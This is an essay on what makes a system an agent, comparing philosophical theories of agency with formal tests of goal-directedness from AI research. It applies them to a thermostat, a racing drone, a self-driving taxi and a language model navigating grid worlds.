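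One worry about the intentional stance is that people adopt it far too readily. In their 1944 study, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving in and around a rectangle. Asked to write down what had happened, all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. The shapes had no sensors and could not respond to anything. People also attribute mental states to AI systems, and Dung cites research that found these attributions depend heavily on superficial features such as physical appearance.

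A follower of Dennett can reply that we should judge a description by how well it predicts, not by how natural it feels. Suppose the big triangle appears to be chasing the small one. If it were, it should go round anything that blocked its way. Nobody can block its way in a recorded film, and if the film-makers had moved the small triangle elsewhere, the big one would have followed only if they had moved it too. A drone blown off course by a gust, by contrast, flies back towards the gate. Dung accordingly treats goals as objective patterns of behaviour that exist whether or not anyone interprets them.

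This reply deals with the film, but it doesn't settle whether the thermostat is an agent. Whether talk of goals is useful depends partly on what the observer knows. A child who has never seen the wiring learns something from being told that the thermostat "wants the room to be warm", but the engineer who built it doesn't. Dennett accepted this because he did not expect a sharp line between things that have beliefs and things that do not. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether the thermostat is an agent will want to examine its internal workings or its history.

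### Why an agent might have to learn

The philosopher Fred Dretske looked at both. In his theory, an action is behaviour that thought controls, and this requires learning. As Butlin sets it out, an output counts as an action only if it meets three conditions:

- the system has an internal state that is correlated with some feature of the environment
- the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state
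- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. As the bird learns, that state comes to cause pecking because it indicates that red pellets are present. Dretske concluded that the state now represents the pellets, and that the bird pecks because it "thinks" they are there.

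A thermostat also contains a state that correlates with the temperature and turns on the heater. But an engineer made that connection, so the thermostat fails the second condition. Dretske's own example was the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some state inside it must track the season and trigger the change, but the plant did not learn to respond to that state.

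Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, when evolution or design could establish the same one. Two thermostats with identical parts could work in exactly the same way even if one was wired correctly at the factory and the other started with randomly ordered connections and kept rearranging them until the room stayed warm. It is hard to see why only one of them should be capable of action. The objection is even harder to dismiss for animals, since a spider that spins its first web without practice seems at least as good a candidate for agency as a bird that has learned to peck at red things.

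Butlin admits that it is unsatisfying to answer only that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents. He suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it. In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) similarly argues that agency requires control, and that a system has control only if the mechanism behind its behaviour is its own. The system makes the mechanism its own by learning which behaviour succeeds.

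Räz illustrates this with a simple game. An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right, then moves one step along a line, and the defender has to move the same way to block it. The defending program starts with no information about what the arrows mean and learns from a reward for each successful block. As it learns, the designers gradually hand control over to it. If they had written the rule "left arrow, move left" themselves, they would have kept control of that response.

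This seems right but incomplete. Designers keep more control than the example suggests, because they also choose the reward, and a good choice can make the outcome nearly inevitable. Räz speaks only of a rudimentary degree of control. He also accepts that, on his view, a newborn baby is not yet an agent, which many people will dislike.

It is also hard to say what counts as learning. Räz points out that depending on the past is not enough. What a thermostat does at 20 °C depends on which threshold the temperature crossed last, but the thermostat has not learned anything. The integral term in a PID controller is a harder case, because it uses past errors to find the heater power that the room needs. The controller's fixed formula does not distinguish this adjustment from learning, because a reinforcement learner also uses a fixed formula to update its estimates.

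### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin agrees with Dretske that an agent must be able to learn, but thinks Dretske's conditions count too many things as agents. AlexNet, a program that sorts images into categories, meets all of them. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with images of pandas. Through training, it learns to answer "panda" when that pattern occurs, because the pattern correlates with pandas. Yet AlexNet does not seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin compares it to a heart, which performs a function well or badly without being an agent.

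He amends this to require that the learning be sensitive to "instrumental value", meaning that a system comes to produce an output because of what the output makes possible later. Information about how outputs affect later inputs must influence the learning process, and the process must promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode. The drone that learned to swing wide before a gate meets this condition, but AlexNet does not, because its answers do not affect its later inputs.

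The amendment also distinguishes the drone from the PID controller. The integral term responds to past errors, and it could never learn to allow a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

Several other systems fail Butlin's test. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. A robot whose programmers gave it an efficient route through a particular maze does things that help it later, but it has not learned to do them. A planner that works out the best course of action from a model its programmers supplied also fails, which would exclude a model predictive controller.

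This last result is awkward because Butlin counts a Q-learner as an agent, although it does not look ahead, and excludes a controller that compares the outcomes of different plans before acting. He looks at a system's history instead of its reasoning at the moment of action because some systems would be hard to tell apart by their present reasoning. Neither AlexNet nor a program that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning does much reasoning about its next output, but their outputs have very different explanations. AlexNet outputs "panda" because that was the correct label for similar images, while the game-playing program moves left because moving left tended to lead to a higher score.

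On Butlin's account, a frozen policy is still an agent because what matters is its history. Swift could no longer learn during its races, but each of its outputs was still the result of the right kind of learning. If somebody recorded Swift's outputs and used supervised learning to train a second network to copy them, the copy would not be an agent, even if it flew in exactly the same way. Butlin accepts this. He also thinks that "swampman", a philosopher's example of a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent immediately.

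Waymo uses large models to teach the smaller ones that run in its self-driving taxis. If a small model learned only by copying a large one, then on Butlin's account the large model might be an agent while the one driving the taxi was not. Waymo has not published enough about its training to show whether its small models learn only this way. But it would be strange if the training method determined whether a taxi is an agent, even when the resulting network and its behaviour on the road were the same. Butlin's account seems more useful for explaining how a machine came to have a goal than for deciding whether it has one now.

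### Agents that keep themselves going

Biologically minded philosophers object that nothing is at stake for any of these machines. In the best-known version of this view, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed three conditions for minimal agency in 2009. Longin (2020) summarises them in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. "Individuality" means that a system itself maintains the distinction between itself and its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw it. "Interactional asymmetry" means that the system is the source of its actions and actively regulates its exchanges with the environment. "Normativity" means that it does so according to norms it generates itself, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

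Even a single cell can meet these conditions. The bacterium *E. coli* alternates between straight runs and random tumbles as it swims. Its runs last longer where there is more food, so on average it moves towards the food. If it finds none, it starves and eventually stops existing as a bacterium. Finding food is therefore good for the bacterium itself, and nobody had to set this as its target.

The thermostat does badly by comparison. We decide whether "the thermostat" includes the heater or only the box on the wall. The householder chose the set point, and a room at 10 °C does the thermostat no harm. A robot vacuum seems closer to looking after itself because it returns to its dock, but it does not repair its brushes or replace its worn-out battery, and an engineer chose the battery level at which it turns back. Swift's designers penalised crashes in training, but people fix the propellers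 when the drone hits a gate in a race. The taxi avoids collisions, but it also depends on a company to keep it in working order.

Barandiaran and his co-authors were sceptical that machines could meet their conditions, but Longin argues that AI systems meet all three. They must distinguish themselves from their environment to interact with it, they use computational resources when they act, and they pursue a goal, such as reducing errors or increasing reward. The argument about goals is unconvincing because the condition requires norms that a system generates itself, and programmers write an AI system's goal into it. A thermostat would also qualify under Longin's looser reading. He adds that if every AI system qualifies, this notion of agency cannot be used to distinguish between them. That may be a reason to keep the stricter reading.

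A common objection to tying agency to self-maintenance is that people do many things unrelated to staying alive, and some, like hunger strikes, that threaten their survival. Defenders can answer that their conditions concern what kind of being can have goals at all. Once a living thing has norms of its own, it may acquire others that conflict with its survival. This reply is coherent, but it doesn't show why self-maintenance has to come first. The CoinRun policy, for example, learned a target that nobody had given it.

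Some things maintain themselves without seeming to be agents. Babcock and McShea point out in *Agency as Internal Control* that a hurricane takes energy from warm air and uses it to form and sustain itself. They accept that it has some agency. Someone who disagrees could appeal to interactional asymmetry, since a hurricane does not seek out warmer water when it starts to weaken.

### Agency in degrees

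Babcock and McShea can accept the hurricane because they think agency comes in degrees. They begin with goal-directedness, which has two marks. "Persistence" is the tendency to return to a path after a disturbance, and "plasticity" is the tendency to find that path from different starting points. A dung beetle that leaves a dung pile with its ball shows both. It keeps to a straight course over stones and through grass, guided by polarised light from the sky. When researchers used shields to block beetles' view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile.

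In this example, the beetle's direction comes from outside it. Babcock and McShea argue that agency depends on how much of the control is inside. Suppose a current carries one swimmer away from the shore, while another swims away to escape noisy children. Only the second swimmer's own wants control her movement. Systems with more agency generally have more internal levels of control, with larger structures directing the smaller ones within them. A rock falling down a well has almost no agency, a bacterium has a little, a beetle has more, and a human has a great deal.

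On Babcock and McShea's view, a beetle that cannot see the sky and wanders aimlessly has more agency than one that finds its way, because nothing outside it is directing its course. They regard this as a strength of their view. They think that agency, like many other biological properties, is most useful in moderation, and that organisms thrive by giving up some control to their environment.

Their reply is consistent, but it has the strange implication that a drone that lost sight of the gates and flew blindly into a wall would be more of an agent than one that flew through them. Adding layers of control might also raise a machine's score. It would be odd to call Swift more of an agent than the Delft drone that won in Abu Dhabi because Swift's learned policy passes its commands through a PID controller, while the Delft drone's policy commands the motors directly. Babcock and McShea do say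 that the link between levels and agency is only a rough guide. Their measure seems to capture independence from the environment, which is at most one part of agency.

Dung avoids this difficulty by using five dimensions instead of a single scale. The table applies them to the three machines. Dung does not discuss these machines, so the entries are inferences from his definitions.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Racing drone | Self-driving taxi |
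|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking or maintaining a state despite disturbances | Minimal at best | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy: starting its own behaviour, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Runs unprompted but does not learn | Runs unprompted after launch, with learned behaviour | Runs unprompted during a trip, with largely learned behaviour |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without help | High | High | High, but lower when remote workers assist |
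| Planning: a learned sensitivity to later consequences | None | Yes, over a short period | Probably, over a longer period |
| Intentionality: having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons | None | None | No evidence of it |

Dung also distinguishes two levels of goal-directedness. In "habitual" control, a system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations. In "goal-directed" control, it chooses by representing possible outcomes, how good each would be and which actions lead to them. The drone's policy looks habitual. The taxi predicts what other road users will do. It may also compare the results of its own options, which would make its control goal-directed, but Waymo has not revealed enough to be sure.

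On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another outright only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that standard, we can't say that a taxi has more agency outright than a thermostat. The taxi is far ahead on planning and learning, but it sometimes asks a remote worker whether a school bus has its lights on, and the thermostat never needs such help. This result sounds absurd as an overall ranking, but it is more informative as a description because it shows how the taxi depends on people.

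The efficacy dimension is the most questionable. It implies that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency. Dung accepts this and adds that they score highly on every other dimension. Even so, efficacy seems to measure a system's power to achieve its goals, which is different from whether it has goals.

Treating agency as a matter of degree also requires a boundary. Dung holds that a system without even minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all, and he uses Dennett's test to decide which systems have it. Whether the thermostat has any degree of agency therefore depends, again, on whether describing it as wanting the room to be warm is useful.

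### Verdicts on the thermostat, the drone and the taxi

Few of these philosophers and scientists discussed all three machines, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from what they wrote. The drone appears to meet Dretske's three conditions, but according to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that nothing artificial could be a product of learning, and concluded that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had earlier discussed learning in artificial neural networks.

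On every account that distinguishes the thermostat from the drone, the case for calling the drone an agent is stronger. The taxi is harder to classify, mainly because so much about its training and planning is secret.

| Account | Thermostat | Racing drone | Self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues), which concerns purpose and not agency | Purposeful (inferred) | Purposeful (inferred) | Purposeful and predictive (inferred) |
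| Useful description (McCarthy, Dennett) | Has very simple beliefs (McCarthy's own) | Has goals (inferred) | Has goals (inferred) |
| Learning (Dretske) | Not an agent (Butlin's reading) | Agent by the three conditions (inferred), but not by Dretske's 1993 remark | Same as the drone (inferred) |
| Learning from later consequences (Butlin) | Not an agent (inferred) | Agent, even when frozen (inferred from his own verdict on frozen policies) | Depends on how its networks learned (inferred) |
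| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde) | Not an agent (inferred from their own doubts about machines) | Not an agent (inferred, as for the thermostat) | Not an agent (inferred, as for the thermostat) |
| Internal control (Babcock and McShea) | Very little agency (inferred) | Some agency (inferred) | More than the drone (inferred) |
| Five dimensions (Dung) | Borderline (inferred) | Agent, without intentionality (inferred) | Agent, probably with more planning than the drone (inferred) |

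## Can a test tell an agent from a device?

Dennett held that it makes sense to treat a system as an agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, but he left observers to judge how much it helps. Computer scientists, several of them at Google DeepMind, have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation. None of their tests classifies a falling stone as an agent, but the tests give different results for the thermostat. Critics argue that the results depend on the observer's choices as well as on the machine.

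### Comparing two explanations of a path

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the idea that one can describe any system in two ways. As a device, it follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs. As an agent, it has a goal and does whatever serves that goal. Their test asks which description makes the observed behaviour more probable. It gives the two descriptions equal odds at the start, and Bayes' rule then gives

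P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the probability that the device hypotheses gave to it. There are many possible goals and many possible rules, so A and D are averages. Averaging penalises flexibility. A family of rules that could have produced almost any behaviour spreads its probability thinly and gives little to the behaviour that actually occurred.

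The researchers tried this in a simulated grid, where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world detects only what is directly in front of it and remembers only its last move. It can face 24 situations, with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion possible rules for a device. There are only four agent hypotheses, one for each balloon. An agent usually takes a shortest route to its balloon but sometimes makes a wrong move, and the researchers' test includes many error rates.

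In one run, the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon. The agent hypotheses gave this path a probability of e^−11.31, or about 1 in 82,000. The device hypotheses gave it e^−18.16, or about 1 in 77 million. Both numbers are tiny because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely, but the ratio between them is what matters:

P(agent | behaviour) = e^−11.31 / (e^−11.31 + e^−18.16) = 0.999

The test classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and did the same for one that followed the walls. A rule that turns the second triangle whenever there is a wall in front explains its path better than a desire to avoid walls. The test classified another triangle as an agent, even though it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The balloon was hard to reach, and a simple reaction to nearby walls would be unlikely to get the triangle there. Neither description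 explained random moves well, and the test gave "device" a 92% probability.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The test strongly favoured the device description when it allowed only agents that never change their goals, but it favoured the agent description just as strongly when it also allowed agents that occasionally switch goals. The triangle's moves were the same in both cases, so the verdict depended on which kinds of agent the observer had thought of.

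Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the boundary between agent and device because "if the temperature is below the target, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the target". In the most general version of the test, which considers every rule a computer could follow, simpler rules start out more likely. Each rule gets a starting weight of 2^−n, where n is its length in bits, so a rule ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. The thermostat's two descriptions are about equally short and predict the same switching, so the probability that it is an agent stays near 50% however long somebody watches.

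One of the networks in AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game Go, can play well without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the position on the board. Describing this network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while describing it as an agent takes only a short sentence, "it wants to win at Go." The same reasoning would make Swift's policy an agent, even though it too only reacts to its latest inputs.

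### Changing what the actions do

If we judge a system only by what it has done, we can mistake luck for aim. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as someone who wanted to stop it would, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. The paper therefore defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

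Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of finding the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

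Suppose the experimenters change the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1. Going left would then find the cheese 70% of the time, so a mouse that is after the cheese should start going left. The experimenters could instead keep the probability at 0.9 and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Going left would again find the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that changes direction in both cases is responding to where its moves take it and to where the cheese is, while a mouse that only has a habit of going right would keep going right in both.

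The mouse needs a fair chance to learn about the change, for example through many runs under the new conditions. If the experimenters secretly moved the cheese for a single run, a mouse that went the wrong way would not have failed the test. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate what happens in one run, such as a step to the left, from the "mechanisms" that hold across runs, such as the slipperiness of the ice and the rule the mouse follows. The experimenters alter one mechanism at a time and record which others change in response. An algorithm uses these results to work out which variables are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve, so the test can identify a goal as well as an agent.

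Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a thermostat whose heater now cools the room. When the temperature falls to 19.5 °C, the thermostat turns the unit on, the room gets colder, and the unit stays on. To hold the room near 20 °C, the thermostat would have to swap its two thresholds, which it never does, so it is not an agent by itself. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test.

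They judge a frozen policy in the same way. If somebody reversed Swift's controls, so that a command to roll left rolled it right, the trained network would keep sending the same commands and the drone would crash. But if the researchers put the same reversal into their simulator, training would produce a policy that could fly with it. On this test, the training process is an agent and the frozen policy generally is not. Butlin reached the opposite verdict on frozen policies, although he too based it on how they were trained.

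A policy with a memory could be an exception. If its training included both normal and reversed controls, it might detect the reversal in flight and respond correctly without any change to the network. Even a thermostat could pass with an extra rule that swaps the thresholds if the room has kept cooling for ten minutes with the unit on. We could say that this thermostat changes its policy when it meets a cooler, or that it follows an unchanged policy that always included the extra rule. The test's verdict depends on which description we choose.

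Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This seems right for the thermostat but less satisfying for the drone, which would fly just as well if somebody deleted the training program. Still, the verdict is a useful reminder that a frozen policy may pursue a target skilfully in familiar conditions and be unable to adjust when its actions start to have different effects.

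### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a number. It assigns a utility, a numerical value, to each outcome, such as +1 if a mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. It then measures how well the hypothesis that the mouse is optimising this utility predicts its choices, compared with random guessing.

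A clumsy mouse may still be trying to get the cheese, so the hypothesis has to allow for mistakes. It includes a setting for competence, which runs from always choosing the worst option, through choosing at random, to always choosing the best. At each setting, the predicted behavior is as random as it can be for a mouse that does that well or that badly. The score uses the setting that best fits the mouse's actual behavior.

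Suppose the cheese is on the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can detect where it is. If the mouse goes the right way with probability p, the best-fitting setting also goes the right way with probability p, and the score in bits is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For a mouse that is right 75% of the time, this is

1 + 0.75 × (−0.415) + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.19 bits

A mouse that is right half the time scores 0, because the goal predicts its choices no better than a coin toss. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which change only the units. Their example is a mouse that is right 80% of the time.

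| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score in bits | Score with natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |

Doubling every utility leaves the score the same, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it cannot affect. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the full 1 bit, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident, and consistent failure is very unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

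They tested the measure on a small simulated grid in which a character has to get past a cliff to reach a goal square. As they made the character act at random more often, the score fell steadily towards zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four squares. When many policies would succeed, success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for the goal.

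If the goal is unknown, a program can search through many utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. In the same experiment, the score found this way stayed between 32 and 36 however large the goal was. The character always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal, "reach those squares", predicted its moves better than the goal the researchers had set. The search can miss the best utility function, so in general the score it finds is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

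A simplified thermostat with a single threshold at 20 °C would score the full 1 bit per decision for keeping the room at that temperature. If somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would make the worst choice every time and still score 1 bit. That replacement disqualifies the thermostat on Kenton and colleagues' test, but it doesn't change the score here unless consistent failure counts as negative.

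MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure covers only the conditions in which the behaviour was observed. In the training levels of CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level" would predict the character's moves equally well, and only moving the coin would show which goal still predicts them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the score could be recalculated after such changes, in line with Kenton and colleagues' approach. This seems the most promising way to combine the two tests, because a goal that still predicts behaviour in altered conditions has much more support than one that fits only the original data.

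They also criticise the earlier test, which MacDermott and another member of the team had worked on. It requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms but doesn't define what a mechanism is. One can draw essentially the same diagram of the mouse with or without those labels, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the labelled version.

The table shows each test's probable result for the three machines. Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat, and Kenton and colleagues discuss both thermostats and frozen policies. The other entries are inferences.

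| Test | Thermostat | Racing drone (Swift) | Self-driving taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which description predicts better? (Orseau and colleagues) | Near 50% | Agent | Probably an agent |
| Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | Not alone, but yes with its designers | Not alone, but yes with its training | The same as the drone, if its networks are frozen on the road |
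| How well does a goal predict its behaviour? (MacDermott and colleagues) | Very well, for the goal of keeping the room at 20 °C | Very well for flying fast through the gates, less well for winning | Probably well, for the goal of reaching the destination safely |

The entries for the taxi would be hard to check. MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires running different policies in the same surroundings, which for a taxi would mean using Waymo's simulator. Even with the simulator, the calculation might be too large to carry out.

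### Goals that fit any behaviour

These tests all need a way to stop arbitrary goals from counting. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that one can interpret any behaviour as maximising some utility function. The function can assign 1 to the complete history of what the system did and 0 to every other history, so that the system gets the highest possible score whatever it did. Even a stone rolling downhill maximises a function like this, so the fact that some utility function fits a system's behaviour is no evidence that the system is an agent.

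One reply appeals to simplicity. If a thermostat switched its heater 40 times yesterday, a goal of switching it at exactly those times takes as long to write down as the record itself and predicts nothing about today. "Keep the room near 20 °C" is much shorter and predicts what the thermostat will do today. The physicist Max Tegmark similarly defines goal-oriented behaviour as behaviour that is easier to explain by its effects than by its cause. A footballer's run towards the net meets this definition, but the flight of the ball does not.

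In the most general version of the test proposed by Orseau and colleagues, simplicity can favour "agent" over "device" only by a limited amount. One can turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by adding a program that works out which actions would serve the goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that this program has a fixed length, so the device description is never more than a fixed amount longer. They suggest penalising descriptions for computing time as well as length, or adjusting the starting probabilities to suit the observer's knowledge and computing power, though the second option explicitly makes the result depend on the observer.

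MacDermott and colleagues instead restrict what a goal can be about. If a goal may refer to the system's own actions, every policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for doing exactly what it does. They therefore measure goals about other things, such as where the mouse ends up. For the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal very little. The restriction excludes Shah's artificial goals, but somebody still has to choose which outcomes to measure. A system strongly directed at an outcome nobody thought of would get a misleadingly low score.

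### Does every verdict depend on a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that choices like these are unavoidable. They start from the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and his co-authors proposed, and argue that checking any of them requires a choice that the system does not determine. They call the whole set of choices a "reference frame".

A tester must first choose where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, we could count a self-driving taxi as a system with or without the remote worker who answers its queries.

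The second question is which variables to use when explaining what caused an action. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, one could describe falling as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball. Kenton and colleagues themselves wrote that whether one finds an agent depends on which variables are in the causal model.

Observers also need a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful. Abel and colleagues joke that a rock could have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. They add that a utility function that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour.

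Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as adapting. A policy looks adaptive because its output changes when its input changes, but it also looks like a fixed rule because the same input always gives the same output. Both descriptions are correct for the thermostat with the extra rule for coolers.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, similarly holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and that adopting any of these interpretations is optional.

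Abel and colleagues are right that these choices matter, but that doesn't make the verdicts arbitrary. A seated passenger on a train can be stationary relative to the train and moving at 100 km/h relative to the ground, and both are facts. The claim "without its designers, this thermostat does not adapt to a reversed heater" includes its frame, so people who prefer a different frame can still agree that it is true.

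The comparison with motion is limited because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. They also leave open how to choose between frames, though they suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a guide. If it is, some frames are better than others. A frame in which the rock is trying to convince us of something would do badly, because physics can make any of the same predictions more simply.

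### Is there anything objective to measure?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. It argues that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of MacDermott and colleagues' examples expose gaps in their measure. A mouse that searches a grid for cheese when there isn't any scores zero, the same as a mouse that wanders at random, because nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. Someone searching her house for keys that she left at work would also score zero. If the grid instead held a black hole that swallowed the mouse whichever way it went, every choice would be equally good, so a mouse that wanted to reach the black hole would look just like one that didn't care.

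These examples show that a low score doesn't prove the absence of a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, but the examples don't show that there is no goal to find. An experimenter could put cheese in the grid and see which of the two mice goes to it.

Identifying the exact goal is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might also run to cream cheese, or to cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. Each experiment can exclude some of these possibilities, but we can always describe a more specific goal that still fits the results. Scientific hypotheses in general have this problem, and researchers usually still prefer one to another. We can't list every goal that Swift's policy might have, but the fact that it doesn't slow down when it has a safe lead is good evidence that winning is not its goal.

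Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the standard models assume a single agent. Suppose two mice are competing for the same cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The first mouse's best move depends on which is true, and the other mouse has to make the same kind of guess about the first. The calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A driverless taxi crossing a junction among human drivers faces a similar problem. This is a serious practical limit, but as they acknowledge, failing to measure agency is not evidence that it is absent.

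They are just as sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

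That experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. It used simple networks that only sorted data points, and the program examined their raw weights without observing the networks running. By contrast, the researchers who redirected the mouse in the maze altered the network's activity while it ran. Some targets evidently have an identifiable place inside a network, though this doesn't show that every goal does.

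Rajcic and Søgaard would accept these measures as useful tools as long as their users state the assumptions, and they recommend observing how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents. This is sensible advice, but their title overstates the case. An observer can choose which model to try, but how well it fits depends on what the system does. If a mouse wanders at random, "it runs to the cheese" will be a bad prediction however the observer sees the mouse.

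### Usefulness as evidence of agency

On Dennett's account, a system is an agent by definition if we can usefully and extensively predict it by treating it as one. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) instead treats that usefulness as evidence of agency, which keeps Dennett's test without making agency a matter of interpretation. Similarly, physicists believe in gravity because it explains how things move, but gravity is not the same thing as the usefulness of talking about it.

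This means a test can be wrong. The rock in the pipe has no aim, but an aim would explain its position, so it is a false positive. The mouse in the empty grid is a false negative. If usefulness made something an agent, it would be hard to explain what the test got wrong in either case.

List considers the evidence for agency especially strong when we can explain a system only by treating it as an agent. The evidence for the thermostat is therefore weak, because we can explain everything it does without mentioning a goal. The evidence for Swift is stronger, because nobody can follow its network by eye. One might object that this reflects only our own limitations, and that a clever enough engineer could explain Swift without mentioning a goal too. List replies that a correct low-level explanation does not make a higher-level one false. For example, a computer that we can describe in terms of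 electric currents may also be running a word processor.

List's reading also avoids the odd result that a thermostat might stop being an agent when a child learns how it works. The child would lose a reason to think of it as an agent, but the thermostat would not have changed. However, if usefulness is evidence of agency, List needs an account of agency that does not mention usefulness. He defines an intentional agent as something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent a target. This at least gives researchers something to look for inside a machine, although a critic could say that the thermostat's set point already represents a target.

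*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives a further reason not to rely on behaviour alone. Agency involves a capacity to act in different conditions, but a system's surroundings may prevent it from showing that capacity. Systems that behave alike can also work very differently inside. The paper argues that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent, because nothing inside it evaluates alternatives. A model predictive controller does compare alternatives, so on this point it would have a stronger claim to agency than a thermostat that kept the room at the same temperature.

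### Tests on language models

More recent tests deal with large language models, which researchers increasingly use as the decision-making part of larger systems. A model that fails at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues separated the two by measuring how well a model could do the relevant parts of a task and calculating how well it should do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. If a model can do each of two necessary steps 90% of the time, for example, it should complete both about 81% of the time. If it completes both only 50% of the time, a lack of ability at the steps doesn't explain the gap.

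Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that earlier work found goal-directedness to be measurably distinct from performance. They studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

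In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a harder grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. This resembles the policy that kept collecting keys after it had more than enough to open every chest. The model may have done this because keys are usually worth having in the text it learned from.

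The useless key also shows a weakness in the earlier tests. Orseau and colleagues' hypothetical agents choose their wrong moves at random, and MacDermott and colleagues' agents are as random as their level of success allows. "Reach the goal square" correctly predicts about 97% of the language model's moves in the grids without a door, so it would score very well. But the remaining mistakes follow a pattern, and a test that treats them as noise would miss it.

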